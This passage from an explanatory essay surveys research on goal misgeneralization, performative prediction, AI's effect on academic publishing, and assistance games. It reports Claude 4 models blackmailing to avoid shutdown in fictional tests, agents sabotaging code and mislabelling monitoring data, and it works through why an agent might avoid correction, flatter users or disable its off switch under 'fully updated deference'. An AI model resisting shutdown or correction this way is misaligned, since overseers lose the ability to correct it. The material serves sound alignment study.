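Even if some training levels distinguish the two goals, the error can be too small to notice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for scores between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the goals. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere does as well as possible on all the other levels, so its average loss is at most α. If training can stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best possible, it can stop at this policy when α is at most ε.

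With α = 0.01 and a loss of 0.8 in each separating level, the proxy policy falls short by 0.008 on average during training. If every level after release is a separating level, it falls short by 0.8. The theorem shows that training can end with such a policy, but does not give the probability.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by how far the agent falls short of the best possible score. They call this shortfall regret, which is not the same as the regret of a no-regret learner. If a mouse runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese elsewhere produce large shortfalls, so they come up more often. In the maze where standard training needed such levels to make up 10% of the total, every version of this method succeeded with 1%. The strongest version, which calculated the best possible score exactly, worked in all three mazes at every percentage tested, down to one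 such level in 100,000.

If no level distinguished the goals, the method had nothing to select unless it could also edit levels to create ones that did. It also needs a correct reward for the levels it finds, which is easy to provide for cheese but not for the sales team's letters to clients.

### Asking a mentor

An agent could instead ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests this in CoinRun. The researchers trained one agent on levels with the coin at the end and a second, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played levels with randomly placed coins, and the mentor chose its next action whenever it asked for help. Asking carried no penalty, so the researchers compared methods at equal rates of asking, over 1,000 generated levels.

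The first experiments used the agent's own uncertainty about what to do to decide when it should ask for help. There were five versions of this signal. In one, the agent asked when its most likely action had an unusually low probability compared with training. All five versions did better than playing without help, even with very few requests, and they performed about equally well.

Most of the requests came too late, however. The agent rarely made one when it met the coin in the middle of a level. It usually made them after it had missed the coin and reached the far right wall, where there had always been a coin in training and now there was none. In a setting with higher stakes, the harm might already have happened by then.

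Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, a network that scores how much an observation differs from the training data. It did barely better than the uncertainty signals when applied to the screen image, and clearly better when applied to the agent's internal representation of the image, though its requests still did not track the coin. Neither version beat asking at random moments. Random requests also clearly beat the uncertainty signals, probably because many of them came early, while the mentor could still steer the character to the coin.

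To see how well asking for help could work, the researchers trained two more systems directly on the test levels, which a developer normally could not do. Both learned when to hand over to the mentor and did far better than every other method. The system that used the screen image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The system that used the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was absent. It mostly asked near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

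Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. In training, an agent that ran right got every coin without having to recognise one. So the training that produced the wrong goal also left the agent without the information it would need to notice its mistake. The robot in Lavaland avoided this problem because its features still reflected that something was different. Help also changed only single actions, not the agent's policy or goal, so an agent rescued in one level would run past the coin in the next. Trinh and colleagues suggest having the agent learn from the help as a next step.

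Unlabelled experience may also help. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised to the coin when it kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved, even though it received no reward information there. Seeing the coin away from the end of the level can show an agent that there are two possible goals. To choose between the yellow gem and the red line, though, an agent would need some information about the designer's wishes.

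### Values taught with reasons

The CoinRun agent learned only from pixels and points. A large language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people value and why, and its developers can supply reasons along with examples. A model that has learned the reasons might work out what to do in a situation nobody foresaw, without further feedback. If so, a frozen goal could keep working for much longer than these games suggest.

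In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether teaching a model the reasons behind preferences can resolve the kind of ambiguity that misled the CoinRun agent. They first trained one copy of a small model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations that expressed those preferences. The first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The conversations were consistent with both values, so the documents determined which one each copy learned.

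They then applied the method to a more serious problem. In a set of fictional tests, a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. The training examples were short conversations, very unlike the tests. Training on documents that explained the desired conduct, and then on these examples, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training only on examples, with the reasoning written out, left the rates at 48% and 14%. With enough such examples, the second model did about as well without the documents.

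Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic dealt with similar behaviour in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the safety training for these models had consisted of chat, without the tools that an autonomous agent uses. Anthropic's researchers concluded that this gap was largely responsible, and experimented with several kinds of additional training:

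| Additional training | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of refusing to do harm in scenarios like the tests | Average over three tests | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discuss the ethical reasons | Average over three tests | 22% | about 3% |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, plus stories about well-behaved AI | Blackmail test | 65% | 19% |

In the most efficient training data, the user rather than the AI faced an ethical dilemma. The user asked for advice, and the model gave a careful answer based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how its models should behave. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. The quality of the reasoning mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution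 better, the rate of harmful behaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

Training on the test scenarios had the same weakness as training with the coin always at the end. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios of this kind, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations very different from the training scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

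These results are good evidence that giving reasons helps values carry over to unfamiliar situations. They are weaker evidence that a developer who gives reasons can do without feedback, because Anthropic found the original problem by testing a finished model and corrected it with further training. Kutasov and colleagues also say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests miss.

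OpenAI found a similar effect by rewarding good conduct directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. This model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate evaluations and significantly worse on three. Across all 53, it scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on impossible coding tasks.

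The improvement depended on the reward, because training on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness brought no significant improvement on a representative set of evaluations. A model might also behave better only because it recognises a test, so the researchers looked at 16 evaluations built from real user traffic. The model improved on 14 of them, though by a smaller average of 3.6 points. It also refused more often in everyday chat, 2.7% of the time instead of 1.5%.

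The new behaviour was harder to override. Telling the models to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the ordinary model's average score on health evaluations by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the new model's by 0.12. Telling them to be careful and helpful improved both about equally. This is reassuring about misuse, but it doesn't show whether such a model would be harder to correct if its developers had chosen the wrong trait.

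Most of these evaluations concern conduct that few people would defend, such as blackmail, deception and dangerous medical advice. A model could keep all the relevant values in every new setting and still lack the information that the sales team wants to write its own letters. Openness to correction, one of the traits OpenAI rewarded, helps in such cases, but only if someone corrects the model.

### Side effects of a trained value

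Even in recent models, values do not always carry over to new environments. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in leading models from several developers when they act as autonomous agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data meant for monitoring AI, and coaching whistleblowers. In April 2026 Anthropic also reported that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Working in a team changes an agent's environment, much as moving from chat to tool use does.

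Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, trained models on examples of particular values taken from existing preference data. Training in one value also strengthened related values and sometimes opposing ones. Training in positive values made the models safer, but every value they tried made the models more validating and more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree).

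Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, asked whether developers could foresee such effects. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained four open models on 49 of them, one value at a time, with two training methods. Then they measured how each model's choices changed in scenarios that set two values against each other. If a model sides with a value more often after training, the score is the share of the remaining gap to 100% that training closed. For example, if training on fairness raises the rate at which a model sides with honesty from 60% to 80%, the score is 0.5. If the rate falls, the score is the share of the original rate that was lost, as a negative number, so a fall from 60% to 30% scores −0.5.

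The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted the effect of one value on the other (rank correlation 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match in order). Similarity in the model's internal activity while it applied each value predicted the effect better, at 0.45, but still missed much of it. A similarity measure could reach at most about 0.89 here, because similarity is the same in both directions and the effects are not.

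The same measure was somewhat useful for choosing which values to combine. Liu and colleagues trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values, then inserted into the conversation a reply that violated those values and checked whether the model went along with it. The more similar the values in a set, the better the model tended to hold to them, with a correlation of 0.43. For now, a developer who adds a value to a model has to retest the others.

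## How deployed systems change the world they were trained for

In CoinRun, the researchers changed the environment by moving the coin, but a deployed system can change its own environment because people act on its output. If a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. A traffic forecast that recommends a road can send enough drivers there to congest it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and examines what happens when developers respond, as they usually do, by retraining the model on newer data.

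This theory describes auto-induced distribution shift in predictive models. It is relevant to learned goals because a reward model predicts people's judgements, and the system that uses the reward model can influence those judgements.

### Retraining on data the model helped to produce

Write θ for the numbers that define a model. Once the model is in use and people react to it, new data follow a distribution D(θ), which depends on the model. A loss function measures the model's error on each data point. In repeated retraining, developers deploy a model, collect the data that result and fit the next model to them:

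θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

A video platform might predict how many thousand hours people will spend watching a new series, and promote the series more if the prediction is higher. Without promotion, the average would be 10. Each unit of the prediction raises the average by ε, so a prediction of θ leads to an average of 10 + εθ.

With ε = 0.5, a model that keeps predicting 10 is always 5 too low, because the promotion raises viewing to 15. If the platform retrains after every round, its prediction rises to 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and eventually settles at 20, which is correct because predicting 20 leads to 10 + 10 = 20.

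With ε = 1.2, retraining gives 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and the numbers never settle. The platform would do better to leave the model alone, because a model frozen at 10 is always off by 12, while the retrained model is off by 12, then 14.4, then 17.3. In the car calculation, the slips had a fixed limit and did not depend on the steering. Here every correction causes a new error, which is larger than the old one if ε is above 1.

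Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if

ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity, the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss, or how sharply the error grows as the model moves away from the best fit.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change.

Each round multiplies the distance to the settling point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In the first run above, the distance to 20 halves every round.

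The condition guarantees that retraining will settle, but retraining sometimes settles without it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank whose applicants adjust details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score. A gradual form of retraining settled when applicants adjusted only a little, even though none of the tested levels of adjustment met that method's stricter condition. It did not settle when they adjusted a lot. So updating a model on its latest data works well when people react mildly to the model, but can make things worse when they react strongly.

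### Stable and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces, so that retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that its own deployment would produce. Developers can look for a stable model by fitting to whatever data they get, but to find an optimal one they need to know how people would react to models that nobody has deployed.

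The stable and optimal values are both 20 in the platform example, but they can differ. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the forecast probability of heads is 0.5 + θ and the true probability is 0.6 + 0.25θ. The stable model has θ = 0.133, where both probabilities are 63.3%. The optimal model has θ = 0.2. It forecasts 70% when the true probability is 65%, yet its average squared error is slightly lower (0.230 compared with 0.232) because a more biased coin is easier to predict. A system that optimises its predictions with full knowledge of its own effects can therefore gain by making its subject more predictable, which is a disturbing incentive if the subject is a person's preferences.

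A stable reward model agrees with the judgements of people it has already influenced, so this agreement is weak evidence of whether the influence was good for them.

### When the world reacts strongly

Reactions to a model's predictions are often abrupt. Public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that in Wisconsin, the likelihood of graduating jumps at that cutoff. A tiny change in the model can therefore change a student's outcome, so no finite ε bounds the reaction. In an extreme case, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most one half and 0 if it is higher. Retraining on the latest data then makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

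Farina and Perdomo's remedy is to fit each new model to all the data so far, then pick one of the models at random for each prediction. They prove that this mixture becomes stable however strongly people react, as long as the losses are bounded and the training method is a no-regret learner. In the extreme case, the predictions approach one half, which happens to be optimal. But a stable mixture can also predict badly. If the platform caps its predictions at 100 and ε = 1.2, the predictions end up at 100 while people watch 130. This counts as stable because no permitted prediction would fit better.

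*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) instead adds a penalty for large predictions. With a penalty of 0.5, the platform's update becomes (10 + 1.2θ)/1.5, which settles at 33.3. Viewing is then 50, so the forecast is far too low. But if the platform predicts many series and promotion works equally well for all of them, the settled predictions are proportional to what people would have watched without promotion, which is enough to rank the series.

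Both results qualify the lesson about mild reactions. Retraining can be made to settle even when the world reacts strongly, but less can then be claimed about what it settles on.

### Academic publishing in 2026

Researchers post papers on arXiv, an online archive, usually before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) is the archive's own account of how AI has affected it. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, while the previous doubling took eight years. There used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce independent papers, so arXiv's volunteer moderators only had to hold back the few people who far exceeded it. AI tools have put that limit in doubt. Since October 1, each submitter may send in at most two papers a month.

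arXiv had already changed its rules several times. Gault (2026), a reporter for 404 Media, lists restrictions on review articles and position papers in computer science, a requirement that new authors get an endorsement from an existing one, and one-year bans for careless AI-written submissions, all within about a year. Before the endorsement rule, an academic email address had been enough.

Authors adapt as well. The cap counts a paper only against the person who submits it, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to spread submissions among their members. Submissions rose again in October, to about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen further without the cap.

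STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had a different worry. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, or make progress on them, without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. When hardly anyone could solve such a problem without understanding it, a strong paper was good evidence of both. The programme committee adopted five rules for 2027, which it calls experiments:

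- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors' names are visible to reviewers.
- All submissions are public.
- At least one author has to explain the paper in a video.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI and should disclose how.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20-to-30-minute video talk, as a new proxy to replace one that has stopped working. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. A talk is harder to fake than a paper, but an author could still rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote.

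One institution's rules can also affect another. STOC required authors to put every paper on arXiv before its November 2 deadline, and it received 1,665 papers. arXiv's October total was about 1,600 higher than September's. Many of the STOC papers would have gone to arXiv anyway, so the requirement probably explains only part of the increase.

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, provide a model that fits this mixture of causes. A share α of the data comes from a source that changes for outside reasons, and the rest reacts to the deployed model:

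Dₜ(θ) = (1 − α)D(θ) + αPₜ

For a conference's rules, better AI tools belong to the outside part Pₜ, and authors who rehearse for the video belong to D(θ). The outside part weakens the data's overall reaction to the model. If half the platform's data came from viewers who never see its promotions, an ε of 1.2 would act like 0.6 and retraining would settle again. But the outside part can also change over time, which moves the target. If ε is 0.5 and viewing without promotion grows by 1 each round, the retrained model ends up 2 behind in every round, while a frozen model's error grows by 1 each round. Lee and Zrnic conclude that retraining on recent data works when drift is slow and fails when the changes are unpredictable.

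### A reviewer with a goal from 2024

If a conference had trained an AI reviewer on its decisions up to 2024 and then frozen it, the result is fairly clear, though nobody has published an experiment on this. The reviewer would reward progress on known open problems, difficult technical arguments and prose that reads like a specialist's. In 2026, it would give high scores to many papers whose authors cannot explain them.

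AI can make a strong paper a much weaker sign that its author understands it. In a hypothetical example, 100 strong papers come from authors who understand them and 5 from authors who don't, so the author of a strong paper understands it 95% of the time. If AI then adds 100 strong papers by authors who don't understand them, the figure drops to 49%, even though the reviewer scores each paper exactly as before.

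These high scores might be correct for one of STOC's purposes, which is to select the best papers. An important theorem with a correct proof remains important even if its author could not have found it. But the conference also exists to give researchers a place to learn about new work, and a speaker who cannot answer basic questions is of little use to them. In decisions made before 2024, these two purposes hardly ever conflicted, just as the coin in CoinRun's training levels was always at the end of the level.

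The frozen reviewer could also miss cases where authors split one study into several articles. arXiv's moderators are seeing more of these cases, and more thin papers. A reviewer that scores papers one at a time could accept every article from the same study. Authors could also test drafts on the reviewer, or on a similar model, until the score was high enough. The reviewer would then be open to the same kind of exploitation as the frozen reward models in the Atari experiments, with thousands of people searching for its loopholes.

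More accept-or-reject decisions would not necessarily correct it. Human reviewers who judge only the text face the same ambiguity, because a paper by someone who understands the proof may look identical to one by someone who does not. Useful feedback has to come from outside the paper: how the author handles questions, whether other researchers build on the result, and how much of the moderators' time each submitter uses.

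People would also have to tell the reviewer what they now want, and they disagree. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv is using policy to restore a limit that AI removed, so that how much enters the record depends on volunteers' time rather than on how much science is being done. Avasthi argues that work done with AI is still human science because people choose the questions. A reviewer retrained on Avasthi's judgements would presumably accept more of this work than one retrained on the STOC committee's. Continued feedback would keep either reviewer up to date, but it wouldn't settle whose judgements should count.

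Feedback of this kind is also slow. The papers were due in November 2026 and the talks are in June 2027, so the committee will wait about seven months to learn whether the videos identified good speakers, and it can't apply the lessons until the next conference. Meanwhile, submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, rose by 50% and 66% in a year, and submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR tripled to 60,000.

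If AI writes a growing share of papers and reviews, an AI reviewer that is retrained on them will learn increasingly from AI output. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes a proof that generative models trained on their own output converge as long as the share of generated data is small enough. The share of AI-written text in publishing may exceed that limit.

### Could a specification foresee all this?

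Publishing illustrates a stronger claim, that advanced AI systems will change the world faster than developers can anticipate in any specification written beforehand. If so, every fixed goal will eventually fail, however carefully its developers chose it.

The best argument for the claim starts from the fact that ordinary use of writing assistants caused the trouble. An assistant that helped a user produce a better paper did what its developers intended, but the combined effect of everyone using such tools was harmful. To anticipate this in 2024, the developers of one tool would have had to predict how capable rival tools would become, how authors, moderators and programme committees would respond, and what unplanned uses people would find, as they keep doing with ChatGPT. More capable systems will probably cause larger reactions in more areas of life at once, and each system's specification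 would have to allow for the effects of all the others.

Better data may not solve this. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, find a fundamental trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In the worst case they consider, an app's existing users make its predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. The model would then look accurate in the developers' data but fail with new users.

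The best reply is that a specification can state a purpose without predicting events. STOC's two purposes stayed the same between 2024 and 2026, but the evidence that a paper served them changed. A reviewer told to favour correct, important work that its authors can explain would still have a sensible goal today, though it would need a new way to check whether they can explain it. The models that Anthropic trained on reasons are some evidence that AI systems can apply a stated purpose in unfamiliar situations.

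Developers can also train systems to forecast their own effects. Hardt shows that two retrainings are enough to measure the reaction in a case like the platform's. The prediction there rises by 12 and then by 14.4, so ε = 14.4/12 = 1.2. Lee and Zrnic analyse methods that make small changes to the deployed model, observe how the data change and move towards the optimum. People can make such forecasts too. The STOC committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, perhaps many more without new rules. It received 1,665, roughly double the previous year's 800 or so. The forecast was respectable, but the committee already knew how much other conferences had grown, which nobody knew in 2024.

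Training a system to foresee its effects has limits. Hardt's measurement assumes that nothing else changes between the two retrainings. If viewing without promotion rose from 10 to 16 in that time, the same calculation would give 1.7 instead of 1.2. Small trials cannot reveal a cutoff that none of them crosses. As the coin example showed, a system that can forecast its effects can also choose them, so its goal has to specify which effects are acceptable. People still have to write that into the goal or keep teaching it to the system.

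The events in publishing are strong evidence against defining goals as measurable signs, because one of the best signs in a careful, expert field lost much of its value within about two years. They are only weak evidence that every possible specification would fail, because the purposes behind the sign survived. The claim that the world changes too fast for anyone to foresee is also a problem for continued feedback. The world may also change too fast for people to judge, and then a system would learn the wrong thing or learn too late. Slowing the change helps whether a system relies on a specification or on continued feedback. arXiv's cap does this in a small way. Boboris describes it as a stopgap that gives the archive time to improve its moderation and work out good practice with AI.

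## Agents designed to keep learning what people want

Continued feedback helps only if it reaches the system. Shah's car has no reason to cover its own sensors, but an agent that plans ahead can have a reason to avoid correction, depending on how its developers define its goal. In one design, the agent maximises its current estimate of what people want, and their feedback changes that estimate from outside. In the other, its goal is always "what this person wants", and feedback changes only its beliefs about what that is.

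### Why an agent might avoid correction

An essay on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, describes a robot that has to deliver an item from a store. The robot estimates a 60% chance that the user wants the item at home and a 40% chance that they want it at the office. It acts on the more likely reward function, which gives 1 point for a home delivery and 0 for an office delivery. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If the robot is heading for the wrong place, the user will tell it, and it will change its estimate and turn around.

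That change would be a loss by the robot's current estimate. If it passes the restaurant, it expects a 0.6 probability of delivering to the home, which is worth 0.6 points. A detour that avoids the user is worth 1 point minus the penalty for the detour, so the robot would accept a penalty of up to 0.4 points. Averaging the two reward functions weakens this incentive but does not remove it. A home delivery then scores 0.6 and an office delivery 0.4, so passing the restaurant is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, less than the 0.6 for avoiding the user.

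*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that updates its values in this way as selecting the values it will come to have. Armstrong suggests picturing it as a series of agents, each of which determines its successor's values. Today's robot gains nothing from a successor that delivers to the office. It could prevent this without avoiding feedback altogether, by asking only a flatmate who would like the item at home.

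Developers could instead have the robot count the rewards it will receive under whatever estimate it holds at the time. The robot would no longer have a reason to protect its current estimate, but it would have a new reason to steer the estimate toward something easy to satisfy, for example by persuading the user to choose the nearer address.

The Atari agents never blocked people's outside updates to their reward models, because no joystick move gave them access to the reward model. Agents that can send email and edit code have more ways to interfere with updates. Researchers have since seen language models act to keep training from changing their values.

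*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) distinguishes three ways to stop an agent from resisting changes. The first is to adjust the reward so that the agent is indifferent to a change. The second is to build an agent that ignores the possibility of change. For example, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of each action as if the agent will always act optimally afterwards, so it disregards the chance that someone will alter its policy. Such an agent won't avoid feedback or seek it. The third is to make the agent uncertain about its reward function, as assistance games do.

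The Arbital essay also suggests that the robot could learn, as it would any other preference, that the user doesn't want it to avoid them to escape correction. The user would obviously say so if asked. OpenAI did something similar when it rewarded a model for openness to correction. This method suits systems that reason only approximately, but the agent accepts correction only if it has learned that preference properly.

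### Rewards that users adjust

In a 2025 essay, "The Era of Experience", the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed agents that learn mainly from their own experience over months or years. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), these agents could build reward functions from measurable quantities such as costs, error rates and health data, and adapt those functions as feedback arrives. Jikguard's *AI has grown beyond human knowledge, says Google's DeepMind unit* gives two examples. The reward for helping a user get fit might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and the reward for helping a user learn Spanish might be the user's exam results.

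This approach is appealing because a little human feedback could direct a lot of learning from measurements that are easy to collect. But the blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that Silver and Sutton don't explain which observations should become rewards, which signal should take priority when two conflict, or how later evidence should revise what the agent has learned.

The agent's incentives depend on the details of its design. Suppose a fitness agent earns 1 point per 1,000 steps and has the user walking 10,000 steps a day. If the user complained of exhaustion, the system would adjust the reward and the agent would aim for 6,000. Measured by the current reward, the complaint would lower the agent's score by 4 points a day, so an agent that maximises this reward gains by discouraging complaints. An agent that maximises the user's reported satisfaction has no reason to protect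 the step count, but it gains from anything that raises reported satisfaction, including flattery.

The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises Silver and Sutton's case for safety. They argue that agents could learn to recognise unintended consequences and adjust, while users' feedback refines the rewards. They add that real-world constraints, such as the time a medical study takes, would slow progress.

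The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that this leaves the main technical problem unsolved. He expects an agent whose behaviour comes almost entirely from such rewards to be "sociopathic", whether or not it thinks explicitly about its reward signal. He grants that continual learning has an advantage, because an agent becomes familiar with new things by trying them and so should spend little time outside its experience. He makes exceptions for irreversible actions and for situations the agent deliberately avoids, as in the delivery robot's detour.

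One reader replied that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway before such agents can become extremely capable, and would then have tools for alignment too. Byrnes agrees that ordinary debugging should remain effective against dishonesty in current language models, because developers can easily get feedback on flagrant lying and cheating. He is concerned about future systems in which reinforcement learning has a much more central role.

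A questioner also asked what to do if the world changes faster than people can edit the reward function. Byrnes suggested that developers could give AI systems human-like social and moral drives and then accept wherever these lead, much as people entrust the future to the next generation. The questioner objected that later generations have always been able to repair earlier mistakes, and advanced AI may make such repair impossible.

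Byrnes's main objection seems right. Silver and Sutton propose that people adjust the agent's rewards, but they give no reason why a capable agent would allow this.

### A goal that points to a person

The delivery robot has no reason to avoid the user if its score depends on where the user actually wants the item. Its utility function then has a fixed definition, which is the expected utility given everything the robot will ever observe. The Arbital essay stresses that the definition must include future observations, because one based only on past observations would be the same as the original design. Passing the restaurant is now worth 1, because the robot will deliver to the right place, and avoiding the user is worth 0.6. The robot would give up as much as 0.4 in utility to meet the user, the same amount it would previously have given up to avoid them.

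Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues turned this idea into a formal model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. It would be a mistake for a robot to adopt the inferred function as its own. When a person wants coffee in the morning, the robot should want the person to have coffee, rather than want coffee for itself.

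Their model is the standard form of an assistance game:

- A person and a robot act in the same environment.
- Both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the environment, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the person wants.
- Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches the person.

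The robot always acts to maximise the expected total of R. Because the robot and the person share this objective, the robot has a reason to learn and the person has a reason to teach.

A person teaching a robot what they want may do something that would be a slight mistake if they were working alone. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the person and a staple 0.49. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. After seeing this, a robot that initially considered every division of value between the two products equally likely, and assumes the person is working alone, would estimate that a paperclip is worth 0.75. It would make 90 paperclips, which are really worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their own items are worth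 0.02 less, but the robot infers that the two products are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

In the model, what the person wants (θ) is unknown but constant. Describing people whose wants change during the game requires a different model.

### The off-switch game

An assistance game can also give a robot a reason to let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a robot considering an action whose value to a person, U, is uncertain. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

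Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1. If the person always judges correctly, they will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting for their decision is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. If they make the wrong choice 10% of the time, they will stop some good actions and allow some bad ones, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 5.7, still much better than acting at once.

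The result changes as the robot becomes more confident:

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |

With a perfect judge, waiting is always at least as good as acting. With the judge who errs 10% of the time, the robot stops deferring once the probability rises above about 0.947. At a probability of 0.99, it would defer only to a judge who errs less than about 2% of the time.

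Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result for a perfect judge. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The person's decision is valuable because it carries information about U. If the switch went off at random, like a lightning strike, waiting would never be better than the best of the other two options.

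For a person who makes mistakes, and a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they find

Δ = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here r is the average rate at which the probability that the person allows the action rises with the action's value, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive to wait is therefore strong when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions closely follow what is good for them, but it disappears when the robot is confident and the person often errs. Sometimes it should disappear. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

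Developers can't solve the problem by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because it then becomes less useful. The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

Later studies extended the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, confirm that an AI system must be uncertain about the person's utility to leave its off switch alone. But some uncertainty is not enough. In the bottom row of the table, a robot that is still 1% unsure bypasses a fallible judge.

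### Fully updated deference

The table takes the robot's confidence as given, but a robot that keeps learning can become more confident. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources may have a reason to disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

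Suppose, with the same numbers, that the robot could disable its switch, study the person's messages for a month without any loss of value, and then judge the action with an error rate of 1%. That plan is worth 0.7 × 0.99 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.01 × 20 = 6.87. Waiting for the judge who errs 10% of the time is worth 5.7. The robot would therefore have a reason to disable the switch today, while it is only 70% confident.

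A system that learns its goal from people defers to them because they have information about that goal that it lacks. Once it has learned everything it usefully can from them, it no longer has that reason to defer, and a system that predicts this may resist shutdown even earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Many alignment researchers cite it as a reason to doubt assistance games.

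If the robot's beliefs are accurate, people lose nothing when it stops deferring. At 0.99, they get 9.7 on average instead of 8.89. The danger is that the robot becomes confident in something false. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), describes a hypothetical AI that considers only three possibilities for what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When people object to the blue paperclips it is making, it concludes that they want one of the other two. If it can find out which one and then fill the universe with it, it has no reason to let people switch it off.

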